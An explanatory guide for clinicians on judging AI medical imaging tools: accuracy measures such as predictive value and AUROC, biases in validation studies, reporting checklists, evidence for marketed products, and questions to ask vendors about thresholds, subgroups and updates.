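# How clinicians can appraise the output of AI imaging tools: heatmaps, stated confidence, vendor claims and feedback to developers

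## What AI imaging tools show and the measures used to judge them

AI imaging tools are software that uses a trained model to flag, score, outline or describe findings on medical images. To train the model, a developer feeds it thousands of labelled images (pneumothorax present, pneumothorax absent) and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Hospitals then run the finished model on new patients' images, and a clinician reads each image alongside the output. Radiologists use most of these tools, but pathologists, gastroenterologists and eye doctors also have their own. The vendor that sells and supports a tool may not be the developer that built the model.

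To radiologists, an AI tool's output is a kind of test result, which they already know how to question. They ask which patients the researchers studied, what they compared the result with, and what a false result looks like. Most of that training applies to AI tools unchanged, but it helps least with the question of what a false result looks like.

### Kinds of tool

| Kind | Purpose | What appears on the screen |
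|---|---|---|
| Triage | Move urgent examinations up the reading list | A flag against the examination, sometimes with an alert |
| Detection | Point to places that deserve a second look | A box, outline or heatmap on the image, often with a score |
| Diagnosis | Estimate how likely a finding is to be a given disease | A score or category |
| Report drafting | Write findings for the radiologist to edit and sign | Text |

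Triage tools change the order in which radiologists read scans. US rules allow this class of software to notify clinicians that an examination is waiting, but not to mark a place on the original image. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of outpatient imaging centres, credits such a tool with cutting the mean reporting time for radiographs that show a fracture from about two days to under eight hours. The evidence is the company's own before-and-after comparison, which covers more than 510,000 examinations between 2022 and 2025. Reporting also became faster for radiographs without a fracture, which reordering a queue cannot achieve by itself, so something else probably improved over the same years.

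One product often handles both detection and diagnosis. For example, a mammography tool may circle a mass and attach a score for the suspicion of cancer. Other tools outline organs for radiotherapy planning or measure an aorta, so the clinician checks an outline or a measurement instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Boxes and heatmaps can look alike on screen but are produced differently. A detection model learns to draw boxes from examples in which people marked the location of the finding. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the output. Software usually computes it from a model that was not trained to locate anything.

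Tools that draft reports are the newest kind. They use vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text. A draft may contain a dozen separate claims, each of which can be wrong on its own.

### One chest radiograph, from detector to display

Suppose a man arrives in the emergency department with sudden chest pain, and a radiographer takes a chest radiograph. The detector produces a digital file containing the image and a header with details such as the patient's age, the view and the machine. The hospital's network sends one copy to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system, the store from which radiologists open images) and another to the AI tool, which may run in the hospital or on the vendor's servers.

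The tool checks the file's header to confirm that the image is a type it can handle, such as a frontal view of an adult. It shrinks the image to the size the model takes, often far fewer pixels than the detector recorded, and evens out the brightness. The model then calculates a number for each finding on its list. For pneumothorax, air that has escaped into the space around the lung, this patient's number is 0.62.

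That number is the confidence score. It looks like a probability but may not be one. If the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 62 of every 100 patients with this score will have a pneumothorax.

Next the tool compares the score with its threshold, also called the operating point, and raises a flag if the score is higher. The radiologist sees a flag for pneumothorax if the threshold is 0.50, but not if it is 0.70. When there is no flag and the display omits the score, the radiologist can't distinguish this patient's result from a score of 0.02. Somebody set the threshold in advance by deciding how many false flags to accept for each pneumothorax caught.

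How the result reaches the reader depends on the product. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a chest CT on which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and another needs a separate login. Each tool has a different definition of "urgent". The article's main source sells software that combines such outputs, so he has reason to emphasize the problem, but two flags on one screen may still mean different things.

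The radiologist knows things that many tools never receive, such as the sudden onset of the pain and last year's radiograph. That knowledge is useful only if the flag does not override it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against evidence one would otherwise have acted on, can lead the radiologist to disregard it.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUROC

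Every measure of accuracy compares the tool's output with a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether the finding is present. This might be a CT scan for a pneumothorax or a biopsy for a breast mass.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag. Both measures take the patient's true status as given, but a clinician who sees a flag does not know that status. The relevant measure for the clinician is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct in a given group of patients. It depends heavily on how common the finding is in that group.

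Take a tool with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% of patients have the finding | 1% of patients have the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 100 | 10 |
| True flags | 90 | 9 |
| Missed findings | 10 | 1 |
| Patients without the finding | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | about 8% |

The model and the threshold are identical in both columns. In the first group a flag is a coin toss, and in the second about eleven flags out of twelve are false. In symbols, with *p* for the share of patients who have the finding:

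$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Clinicians who use likelihood ratios can work out more quickly how likely a flagged patient is to have the finding. A flag from this tool is nine times as likely in a patient with the finding as in one without it (0.90 divided by 0.10), so it multiplies the odds of the finding by nine. Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

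False flags also take time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. In the right-hand column above, someone would have to check 108 flags for nine real findings.

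Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more patients who have the condition. Suppose a higher setting lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 97%. In the 1% group, the tool now raises 8 true flags and about 30 false ones, so roughly one flag in five is correct, and it misses two patients instead of one. Whether this is better depends on what happens to the extra patient missed. No accuracy measure accounts for the difference in harm between missing a tension pneumothorax and missing a small nodule.

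Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so studies often summarize performance across all thresholds with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-flag rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the finding higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

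AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it measures only how well they rank cases. If a software update halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, yet a tool with its threshold at 0.50 would stop raising flags. AUROC also does not depend on how common the finding is, so a tool with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false flags in a screening clinic. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, a clinician needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use and a reasonable estimate of *p* in the local patients.

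### Where the comparison with a familiar test breaks down

The meaning of an AI flag depends on how likely the finding was beforehand, as with a raised D-dimer, the blood test that doctors use to help rule out a clot in the lungs. A raised D-dimer rarely means a clot in a patient whom nobody suspected of having one, and clinicians allow for that without calculating the probability.

The value of an accuracy figure also depends on the reference standard. If the developer took the labels from radiologists' written reports, a high figure shows that the tool reproduces those reports, including their omissions. The same figure is stronger evidence if the labels came from CT.

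A radiologist's knowledge of artefacts carries over poorly to AI tools. Streaks beside a metal hip have a physical cause, and a radiologist recognises the pattern and allows for it. A model's errors have no such physical cause. Many chest radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" also show a chest drain, because a drain is the treatment, and a model can learn to respond to the drain. A shortcut is a feature like this, which accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't part of it. A model that relies on the drain will do well on treated patients but may miss an untreated patient who needs help, with no visible artefact on the image to alert the radiologist.

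AI tools also change between versions, so last year's accuracy figure may describe software that the hospital no longer runs. Laboratories replace their D-dimer assays too, but seldom, and they check the new assay against the old. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan for an AI tool, which lets the manufacturer make modifications set out in advance without a new submission for each. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Generative tools, which compose text, can change in more ways. According to Mondaq's summary in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 notes that their outputs vary, and that they can change through their prompts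 and guardrails as well as through the model.

The threshold raises a similar difficulty, because a developer who chose it using one hospital's patients cannot be sure that it will balance sensitivity and specificity the same way at another, where the scanners, patients and severity of disease may differ. SimonMed also reports how much local adaptation can change a model's performance. The company retrained a report-drafting model on more than 150,000 of its own chest radiographs and tested it on consecutive patients from 143 centres. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with what the company calls a modest reduction in specificity across findings. Some of that gain may reflect real learning, but a lower threshold would also raise sensitivity and reduce specificity, so these two changes alone cannot show how much each contributed.

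### How many tools there are, and who uses them

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, of which 1,230 (about three-quarters) were for radiology. Authorisations rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025. According to IntuitionLabs, the September list includes decisions only up to 29 June 2026.

Not all of the 1,230 devices flag disease. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* also includes whole scanners that use AI to sharpen their pictures, and software that measures or processes images. In a copy of the list that ran to the end of September 2025, 24 of that month's decisions were for radiology. Eleven of these carried the code for image-processing software, four were MRI or X-ray machines, and only two carried the triage code. Earlier that year, Carey also found in *Radiology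 drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that image processing was the most common code among the new entries. The list can also miss AI devices, because the FDA compiles it largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the agency warns that it is not comprehensive.

Authorisation is also weaker evidence than many clinicians suppose. Mesko counts 1,553 of the 1,614 devices as cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed for studies of the devices cleared by early December 2025. He linked 34 to a registered prospective trial and found three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or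 readmission. The search might have missed trials registered only outside the United States, though hardly enough to change the overall finding. The FDA still considers the review necessary, and refused to exempt radiology AI devices from premarket notification because of variable performance and the risk of false results, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

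The firmest figures on the use of AI in practice come from the United Kingdom, where the Royal College of Radiologists bases its 2025 workforce census on responses from every clinical director of radiology. Three-quarters of departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, according to *More work than relief*, AuntMinnieEurope's article on the census. About 58% use it to help identify features on scans and 11% to draft reports.

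Individual radiologists report less use. *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (HealthExec, 2025) describes a teleradiology company's 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, in which 57% said they did not use AI routinely. The two results can both be true because a department counts as a user if it runs one tool on its stroke scans, even when most of its radiologists never open the output.

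The use of AI to draft radiology reports has spread ahead of authorisation. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, although the FDA does not yet tag such devices and its public summaries leave out most of what companies submit. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc, a maker of triage software, announced the designation in June 2026 for a tool that drafts chest radiograph reports. The designation gives a product priority in review but does not permit its sale. Yet Mosaic Clinical Technologies, in *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026), claims that its investigational models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, under a research protocol and with a radiologist reviewing each one.

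## Reading the study behind a tool

Regulators seldom require a new clinical trial, so a clinician who wants to know how well a tool works usually has to read the published papers. In Europe, a manufacturer must submit clinical evidence to obtain the CE mark that lets it sell a device, but that evidence stays confidential, so peer-reviewed papers are often the only accessible source (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*).

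Most of these papers describe diagnostic accuracy studies, which measure a tool's sensitivity, specificity or AUROC on a set of images. Design flaws can make a tool look worse than it is, but most of the common ones make it look better.

### Who the patients were

The methods section should explain how the researchers chose the images. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, tell authors to state whether they used a consecutive series (every eligible patient in a set period), a random sample or a convenience sample.

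Researchers often enrich the sample by adding patients with the disease until they make up a third or a half of it. This keeps the study smaller, since a consecutive series needs about 10,000 patients to include 100 with a finding that 1% of patients have. Enrichment inflates the positive predictive value, but it does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated within one group, either patients with the disease or patients without it. In the earlier example, about 8% of flags were correct when 1% of patients had the finding, and the same tool would reach 90% if half of them had it.

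The choice of cases and controls can distort the results more. Suppose a tool finds 98% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones. If nine out of ten cases in the study are large, its sensitivity is 94%. On a ward where half the pneumothoraces are small, the same tool has a sensitivity of 79%. Healthy controls inflate specificity in the same way, because a fit young outpatient's radiograph rarely has the skin folds and bullae that a model can mistake for a pneumothorax. A test set made up of cancers that radiologists had missed has the opposite effect, making a tool look worse than it would in a clinic.

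Round numbers, such as 500 patients with the disease and 500 without, are a sign that the sample was hand-picked. So is a large gap between the number of eligible patients and the number analysed. Excluding rotated, blurred or portable radiographs usually raises both the reported sensitivity and specificity, but the tool will have to handle such images in practice.

### What the researchers counted as the truth

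Developers often label large collections of images with software that searches radiologists' reports for the name of the finding. The effect on the study's result depends on whether the tool repeats the reports' mistakes.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax but the reports mention only 80 of them, a tool that has learned to reproduce the reports flags those 80 and misses the other 20. Its sensitivity is 100% when measured against the reports, but its true sensitivity is 80%. A better tool might flag 90 of the 100, including 18 of the 20 missing from the reports, along with 45 of the 900 patients who have no pneumothorax. Measured against the same reports, its sensitivity is only 90%, and its 18 extra catches count as false positives, which lowers its specificity from 95% to 93%, so the study would rank the worse tool first.

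Having a panel of experts label the images removes individual slips, but three radiologists looking at the same supine radiograph may all miss a pneumothorax that only CT can show. Panels can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If the researchers discarded images on which the experts disagreed, only the easier ones remain, and if the experts saw the tool's output, it may have swayed them. A good paper gives the number of experts, their experience and how often they agreed. CLAIM also requires authors to describe any labels that software extracted from reports.

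CT or biopsy is a stronger reference standard, provided that the tool's output does not influence who has it. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 patients with a finding and 90 of 900 without it, and doctors then send every flagged patient for CT but only one in ten of the others. The scans confirm the finding in 82 patients, 80 of whom the tool had flagged. A study confined to patients who had a CT would therefore report a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 80%, and a specificity of 47% when the true figure is 90%. Readers can usually spot this risk in the inclusion criteria, from a phrase such as "patients who underwent both radiography and CT", and then need to know why those patients had the CT.

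### Whether training and test patients overlapped

Data leakage is the accidental use of training data in the test. It typically makes the results too optimistic, according to *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging studies of prediction models.

Leakage is easy to cause with medical images because patients come back. Someone in intensive care may have a chest radiograph every day, each showing the same ribs and the same pacemaker. Suppose such a patient has five radiographs, and the researchers assign each image at random, with an 80% chance of going into the training set. For any one radiograph that lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

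$$1 - 0.2^4 = 99.8\%.$$

If images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the model matches patients it has already been trained on. To prevent this, researchers should keep all of a patient's images in the same set. Warning signs are having many more images than patients and a sentence such as "images were randomly divided". The CLAIM checklist has a separate item on this.

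To a clinician, "validation" suggests a final check, but computer scientists often use the word for the data on which they tune a model or choose between versions. An AUROC from that kind of validation set is too high, because the developers picked the version that did best on it. Because of this ambiguity, Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

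Researchers outside the company may not know which images the developer used for training. This matters most when they test a commercial tool on a public dataset, because only the developer can confirm whether the training data included those images.

### Whether the threshold was fixed beforehand

If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can pick the one that works best for those patients. Sensitivity and specificity then look better than they will be in other patients, particularly if the study is small. With 20 diseased patients, lowering the threshold just enough to detect one more of them raises sensitivity by five percentage points.

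Papers often describe this choice as an "optimal cut-off" or as "maximising the Youden index", which means taking the threshold at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Reporting sensitivity "at 90% specificity" has the same weakness if the researchers found that point on the test data. The safest paper states the threshold as a number and explains that the manufacturer set it or that the researchers fixed it on separate data. The clinician can then check that the hospital's copy uses the same threshold and software version.

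Even with a fixed threshold, chance can make the measured sensitivity too high or too low, especially in a small study. A sensitivity of 90% based on 18 of 20 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. If it is based on 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%.

### Whether the tool worked at another hospital

A model that has learned a shortcut, such as relying on the chest drain, can still score well when the test patients come from the same wards as the training patients. Testing only at the training hospital therefore tends to overstate the model's performance.

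Scanner differences alone can reduce performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes work on 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scans or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC when researchers tested them on scans from another manufacturer or protocol. A model that starts at 0.85 would then rank one in five pairs of patients in the wrong order, up from about one in seven.

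A claim of "external" validation needs checking too. Moons and colleagues define external validation as testing on participants whose data played no part in development, so next year's patients at the same hospital could qualify. For a clinician deciding whether to trust a tool elsewhere, the useful test is on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. A multicentre study may not provide this, since the same hospitals may have supplied both the training and the test images.

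Even a good external result applies to the particular places and machines where the tool was tested. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A hospital still has to test the tool on its own patients.

### Whether radiologists used the tool

Many studies test the tool alone, comparing its output with the reference standard. In most departments, though, a radiologist decides what to do with each flag and may dismiss correct flags as well as false ones. The tool's accuracy in the study can therefore be higher or lower than the accuracy a radiologist achieves when using it.

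Reader studies directly measure whether a tool helps radiologists by having them interpret images with and without it, but the design can favour the tool. If each radiologist reads an image unaided and then immediately rereads it with the output on screen, part of the improvement may come from looking twice. A fairer study leaves several weeks between the two readings and varies their order. Some studies also withhold the clinical history and previous images, which handicaps the unaided radiologists and makes the tool look more useful than it would be at work. Testing how radiologists respond when the tool is wrong requires separate experiments.

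### Reporting guidelines and tools for judging bias

Researchers have turned questions like these into two kinds of checklist. Reporting guidelines list what authors should put in a paper, while risk-of-bias tools help readers decide how far to believe the result. A paper can satisfy every item of a reporting guideline even if the study was flawed, for example because it split its training and test data by image instead of by patient.

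| Checklist | Purpose | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Reporting any study of AI in medical imaging | 2024 update, 44 items |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of an AI-based diagnostic test | September 2025 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting the development or evaluation of a prediction model | April 2024, 27 items |
| QUADAS-3 | Judging bias and relevance in diagnostic accuracy studies | February 2026, four domains |
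| PROBAST+AI | Judging prediction models and the studies behind them | March 2025, 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation |

CLAIM has the broadest scope of the reporting guidelines for imaging, covering both how developers built the model and how they tested it. Some reviewers add up its items into a score, but Tejani and colleagues note that it was not designed for scoring. STARD-AI best fits an accuracy study of a finished tool. Its planners argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) that much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidance, which made studies hard to appraise and compare. The guideline came out on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's registry entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial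 intelligence*. TRIPOD+AI replaces a 2015 checklist that Collins and colleagues say researchers should no longer use.

QUADAS is the standard family of tools for judging accuracy studies in systematic reviews. In *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers first define the ideal accuracy trial for their question and then judge the real studies against it. According to the University of Bristol, they define this trial once per review, draw a patient flow diagram for each study, and then separately judge each accuracy estimate they have selected. Separate judgments matter because a paper might give a sound sensitivity for all its patients but a doubtful one for a subgroup that the researchers picked afterwards. The four domains are participants, index test (here, the AI tool), target condition and analysis.

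*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, a scoping review from July 2026, listed QUADAS-AI, an AI-specific version of QUADAS, as still in development. PROBAST+AI already covers AI models. It is the better choice when a paper describes how the developers built the model, or when the tool outputs a probability, such as the risk that a nodule is cancer.

A clinician with half an hour to read one paper need not fill in any of these forms, but the ideal-trial step is still worth doing. In a few minutes, the clinician can write down which patients, scanners, reference standard and threshold would answer the question for their own department, then mark where the published study differs.

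### How much evidence marketed products have

A tool may have no paper to appraise. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, surveyed 100 CE-marked products from 54 vendors and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them.

Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for products on sale in March 2023. They took 173 products from 90 vendors in an online register, then searched PubMed, the register and the vendors' websites for papers published since 2015. By then, 66% of the products had at least one paper. They sorted the evidence using an established six-level scale. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical performance and the accuracy of the tool alone. Levels 3 to 6 cover its effect on radiologists' diagnoses, on treatment, on patients' health and on costs.

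| Best evidence for each product | 2020 (100 products) | 2023 (173 products) |
|---|---|---|
| No peer-reviewed paper | 64% | 34% |
| Technical performance or accuracy only (levels 1–2) | 18% | 35% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, health or costs (levels 3–6) | 18% | 31% |

The trend is encouraging, but a product needed only one paper to count as having evidence, and 39% of all products had only one to three. The bottom row also counts a small study of radiologists reading with and without a tool alongside a trial that measures survival. It is therefore compatible with Lunde's finding that only three of the devices cleared in the United States had been tested on patient outcomes.

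The quality of the studies improved less than their number. Of the 421 papers that the update added, 172 (41%) used data from more than one centre, up from 30% in the earlier set. Only 66 (16%) were prospective, 44 (10%) used data from more than one country, and 188 (45%) were independent of the vendor. These last three shares were slightly lower than in the earlier survey, but the differences could be due to chance.

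Older products seem to have done better. Among the 85 that appeared in both surveys, the share with published evidence rose from 39% to 81%. Some of that rise reflects extra years to publish. The group also excludes products that had left the market or the register by 2023, which may have had weaker evidence.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) lists three publications for Annalise Enterprise CXR, a triage product that detects 124 findings on chest radiographs. The number of publications doesn't show which findings they tested, so a clinician who wants the product mainly for pneumothorax has to look up the result for pneumothorax and check how many patients in the study had one.

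### MASAI, a randomised trial in breast screening

Antonissen and colleagues single out MASAI and PRAIM, two studies of AI in breast screening published in 2025, too late to be included in their count. They add that prospective evidence of this standard is still rare outside breast imaging. MASAI appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and its title describes it as "a randomised, controlled, parallel-group, non-inferiority, single-blinded, screening accuracy study".

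The participants were women attending screening, so the researchers did not need to enrich the sample with extra cancer cases. Cancer typically affects fewer than one woman in a hundred per screening round. Predictive values from such a trial can carry over to similar programmes, but not to a clinic for women who have found a lump. Because the women were allocated at random, the two groups should have contained similar numbers of cancers, apart from chance, so a clear difference in the number found would probably be due to how radiologists read the images.

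The reference standard is harder to judge. In screening, biopsy confirms cancer in women whom radiologists recall, but women who aren't recalled don't have a biopsy. Any missed cancers are found later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. Researchers can compare the number of cancers found per 1,000 women soon after screening ends, but any sensitivity they calculate at that stage will be too high in both groups. Finding more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The size and type of the additional cancers therefore matter as much as their number.

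Overlap between training and test images is less of a concern in this trial than in a retrospective study. The tool had to be built before it could read the trial's mammograms, so they could not have been in its original training set, although earlier mammograms from the same women might have been. The threshold also had to be set before the tool could be used, so a reader of the study only needs to check that nobody changed it or updated the software during the trial.

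"Non-inferiority" means that the researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin chosen in advance. A reader should find that margin and decide whether it is acceptable. Some mistakes that would count against the tool in a trial looking for a difference make non-inferiority easier to show. For example, if radiologists sometimes used AI in the control group, the two groups would become more alike.

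The term "single-blinded" does not specify who was unaware of the allocation. Hiding an AI score from the radiologist who is meant to use it is hard, and a radiologist who knows that the tool is on may recall women more readily. Readers therefore need to consider the number of cancers found together with the number of women recalled who turned out not to have cancer. Before applying the result, a screening service should also compare the trial's reading routine with its own, because using AI to replace one of two radiologists is a different change from using it to assist a single radiologist.

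PRAIM's title describes a nationwide "real-world implementation" and does not mention randomisation, so the first thing to look up is who decided which mammograms radiologists would read with AI. If the radiologists chose, the groups may have differed from the start, which could bias the result in either direction.

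## Questions to put to the vendor

Even a good published study may describe an older version of the software or a different threshold from the one the hospital will receive. Only the vendor or the developer can say what is in the product on offer. It helps to send the questions before the demonstration, because the salesperson may have to pass some of them on. It also helps to ask for written answers, which the hospital can later attach to the contract.

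### The published buying guides

In *To buy or not to buy*, Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues (2021) drew up the ECLAIR guidelines, a checklist for hospitals considering a commercial AI tool. Some of them worked for companies that sell imaging software, including Gleamer and Siemens. The full checklist covers topics from the tool's purpose to the price of support. A shorter list of ten questions is easier to use in a meeting, but only one of them concerns validation. A buyer who relies on the short list won't ask how the developer chose the threshold, labelled the images or looked for bias.

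Writing for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) advise buyers in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* to consider how often each likely error will happen, whether anyone will notice it, whether that person will correct it, and what happens to the patient if it isn't corrected. By this standard, a badly drawn outline of the liver is less worrying than a bleed missed by a triage tool, because the radiologist can see and redraw the outline, while the patient with the bleed waits longer for the scan to be read.

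*How to apply evidence-based practice to the use of artificial intelligence* offers a shorter prompt, which adds four headings (data, algorithm, training and output) to the usual patient, intervention, comparison and outcome.

### A list of questions

Most of the questions below follow the two main guides. The heatmap questions go further than ECLAIR (Omoumi and colleagues), which suggests asking which visual explanations a tool offers but not whether anyone has tested them.

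| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Intended use | What wording did the regulator authorise? Which patients, views and scanners does it exclude? What appears on screen when the tool can't process an image? |
| Training and test data | How many patients and hospitals supplied images, and from which scanners? Who labelled the images, and what information did they have? |
| Results | What are the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold we will receive? How do they differ by age, sex, scanner and type of finding? |
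| Known failures | What does the tool most often miss? What causes its false flags? |
| Box or heatmap | How does the software produce it? Has anyone compared it with the true location of the finding? |
| Score | Is it a probability? In which patients did the developer check it? |
| Updates | Who decides when to install a new version? What testing comes first? |
| Logs and data | What does the tool record for each examination? Can we export it? Does the vendor keep or reuse our images? |
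| Complaints | Who receives a report of an error, and how soon will they reply? |

### Accuracy at the threshold supplied

A vendor might say that its pneumothorax tool is "95% accurate". Accuracy usually means the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, so it depends on how many had a pneumothorax. If 5% did, a tool that never flagged a pneumothorax would also be 95% accurate.

The developer may instead have tested equal numbers of patients with and without a pneumothorax, and the tool may have classified 95% of each group correctly. That would be a much better tool, but on a ward where 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, only about one flag in six would be correct.

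A sufficient answer gives four counts at the threshold the hospital will receive: patients with a pneumothorax whom the tool flagged, those with one whom it missed, patients without one whom it flagged, and those without one whom it did not flag. From these a clinician can work out sensitivity and specificity, then the positive predictive value for the local ward. The vendor should also say whether CT, an expert panel or the original reports were used to determine who had a pneumothorax. Brady and colleagues regard reporting a single summary accuracy figure as a common fault of weaker products.

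The vendor should state the threshold as a number and say which patients' data the developer used to choose it. Brochures sometimes quote the best sensitivity from one threshold and the best specificity from another, so "up to 97% sensitivity and up to 96% specificity" may describe two thresholds that a hospital cannot use at once. If the hospital can change the threshold, it should ask whether the regulator's authorisation covers the other thresholds.

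### Patients and images outside the intended use

The intended-use statement that the manufacturer gave the regulator should name the finding, the patients, the type of image, the user and the tool's role, such as triage or second reader. A salesperson may describe a broader use. Brady and colleagues say, for example, that if a developer tested an algorithm only on adults, a children's hospital should use it with great caution, if at all.

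The answer should also cover what the software does with an image it isn't meant to read. Some tools may reject a child's radiograph with a message, while others may process it anyway. Rejecting an image without a message is also dangerous, because a radiologist who sees no flag may assume the tool found nothing. The display needs to distinguish "no pneumothorax flagged" from "not analysed".

### Training and test data

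The vendor should state how many patients and hospitals its images came from, because the number of images alone is little help. It should also give the countries, scanner manufacturers, age range and share of patients who had the finding. It should report all of this separately for the training data and the test data, and confirm that no patient appears in both. A hospital that has shared images for research should ask whether these data include its own patients, since a good result on those patients would prove little.

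Omoumi and colleagues also want buyers to look for differences between the hospitals that supplied the data. If one hospital provided most of the pneumothoraces and another most of the normal radiographs, a model could score well by recognising each hospital's scanner.

Omoumi and colleagues suggest asking how many people labelled the images, how experienced they were, and whether they saw the images at full resolution, in their usual viewer, with the clinical history and without a time limit. Labels from radiologists who looked at shrunken images on a laptop are a poor reference standard for small pneumothoraces.

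### Subgroups and known failures

A tool can perform well on average but badly for some groups of patients. For the pneumothorax tool, the obvious comparisons are between older and younger patients, portable and standing radiographs, large and small pneumothoraces, and patients with and without a chest drain. The last comparison matters most if the model may have learned to respond to the drain, a possibility the vendor can't rule out with a single sensitivity figure for all patients.

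Each result should come with the number of patients who had the finding. If the tool caught 11 of 12 pneumothoraces in patients over 80, its sensitivity in that group is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65% to 99%. With so few patients, the vendor is almost guaranteed to find "no significant difference between groups".

Vendors prefer to show their successes, and Brady and colleagues list showing only a system's best diagnoses as another mark of weaker products. When asked where the tool fails, a vendor should name specific errors, such as mistaking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, and say how often they occur. The vendor should also be able to show missed cases and false flags picked at random from the test set. A radiologist may learn more about the tool from ten minutes with these images than from the rest of the demonstration. Omoumi and colleagues also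 tell buyers to ask for the manufacturer's risk analysis, which is part of the technical file behind the regulatory application and should list some of the same problems.

### Boxes, heatmaps and scores

The vendor should first say whether a mark on the image is a box from a detection model or a computed heatmap. The vendor should then report how often the mark overlapped the finding when the flag was correct, and what the mark looked like when the flag was wrong. To show the latter, a demonstration has to include incorrect flags.

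A score of 80 might mean an 80% probability of disease, a score higher than those of 80% of other patients, or just a point on the developer's own scale. If the vendor calls the score a probability, the vendor should have a table showing how many patients at each score level had the finding, and how common the finding was among all the patients in the table. If the score isn't a probability, the vendor should say so in the instructions. Hospitals with several tools need every vendor to explain what its score means. The chief executive quoted by Imaging Technology News lists "another confidence score" among the drawbacks of each extra product.

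### Updates

A new software version can change a tool's results even when the display looks the same. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening tool whose update substantially changed the share of women recalled, so the threshold needed recalibrating. Similarly, if a new version measures nodules as slightly larger than the old one did, a stable nodule may appear to have grown.

The vendor should say how much notice it gives before an update, whether the hospital can delay the update or return to the old version, and how the two versions compare on the same cases. It should also say whether the hospital's copy adapts to local images between updates. In the United States, buyers can ask whether the product has a predetermined change control plan and which changes the plan covers. The FDA discusses these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change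 Control Plan* (2025).

### Evasive answers and follow-ups

| What the salesperson says | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| "It's 95% accurate." | How many test patients had the finding, what confirmed it, and what were the four counts at our threshold? |
| "We've optimised the threshold for clinical use." | What number is it, and which patients did you use to choose it? |
| "It works on any chest X-ray." | May we see the authorised wording, and what happens if we load a child's radiograph now? |
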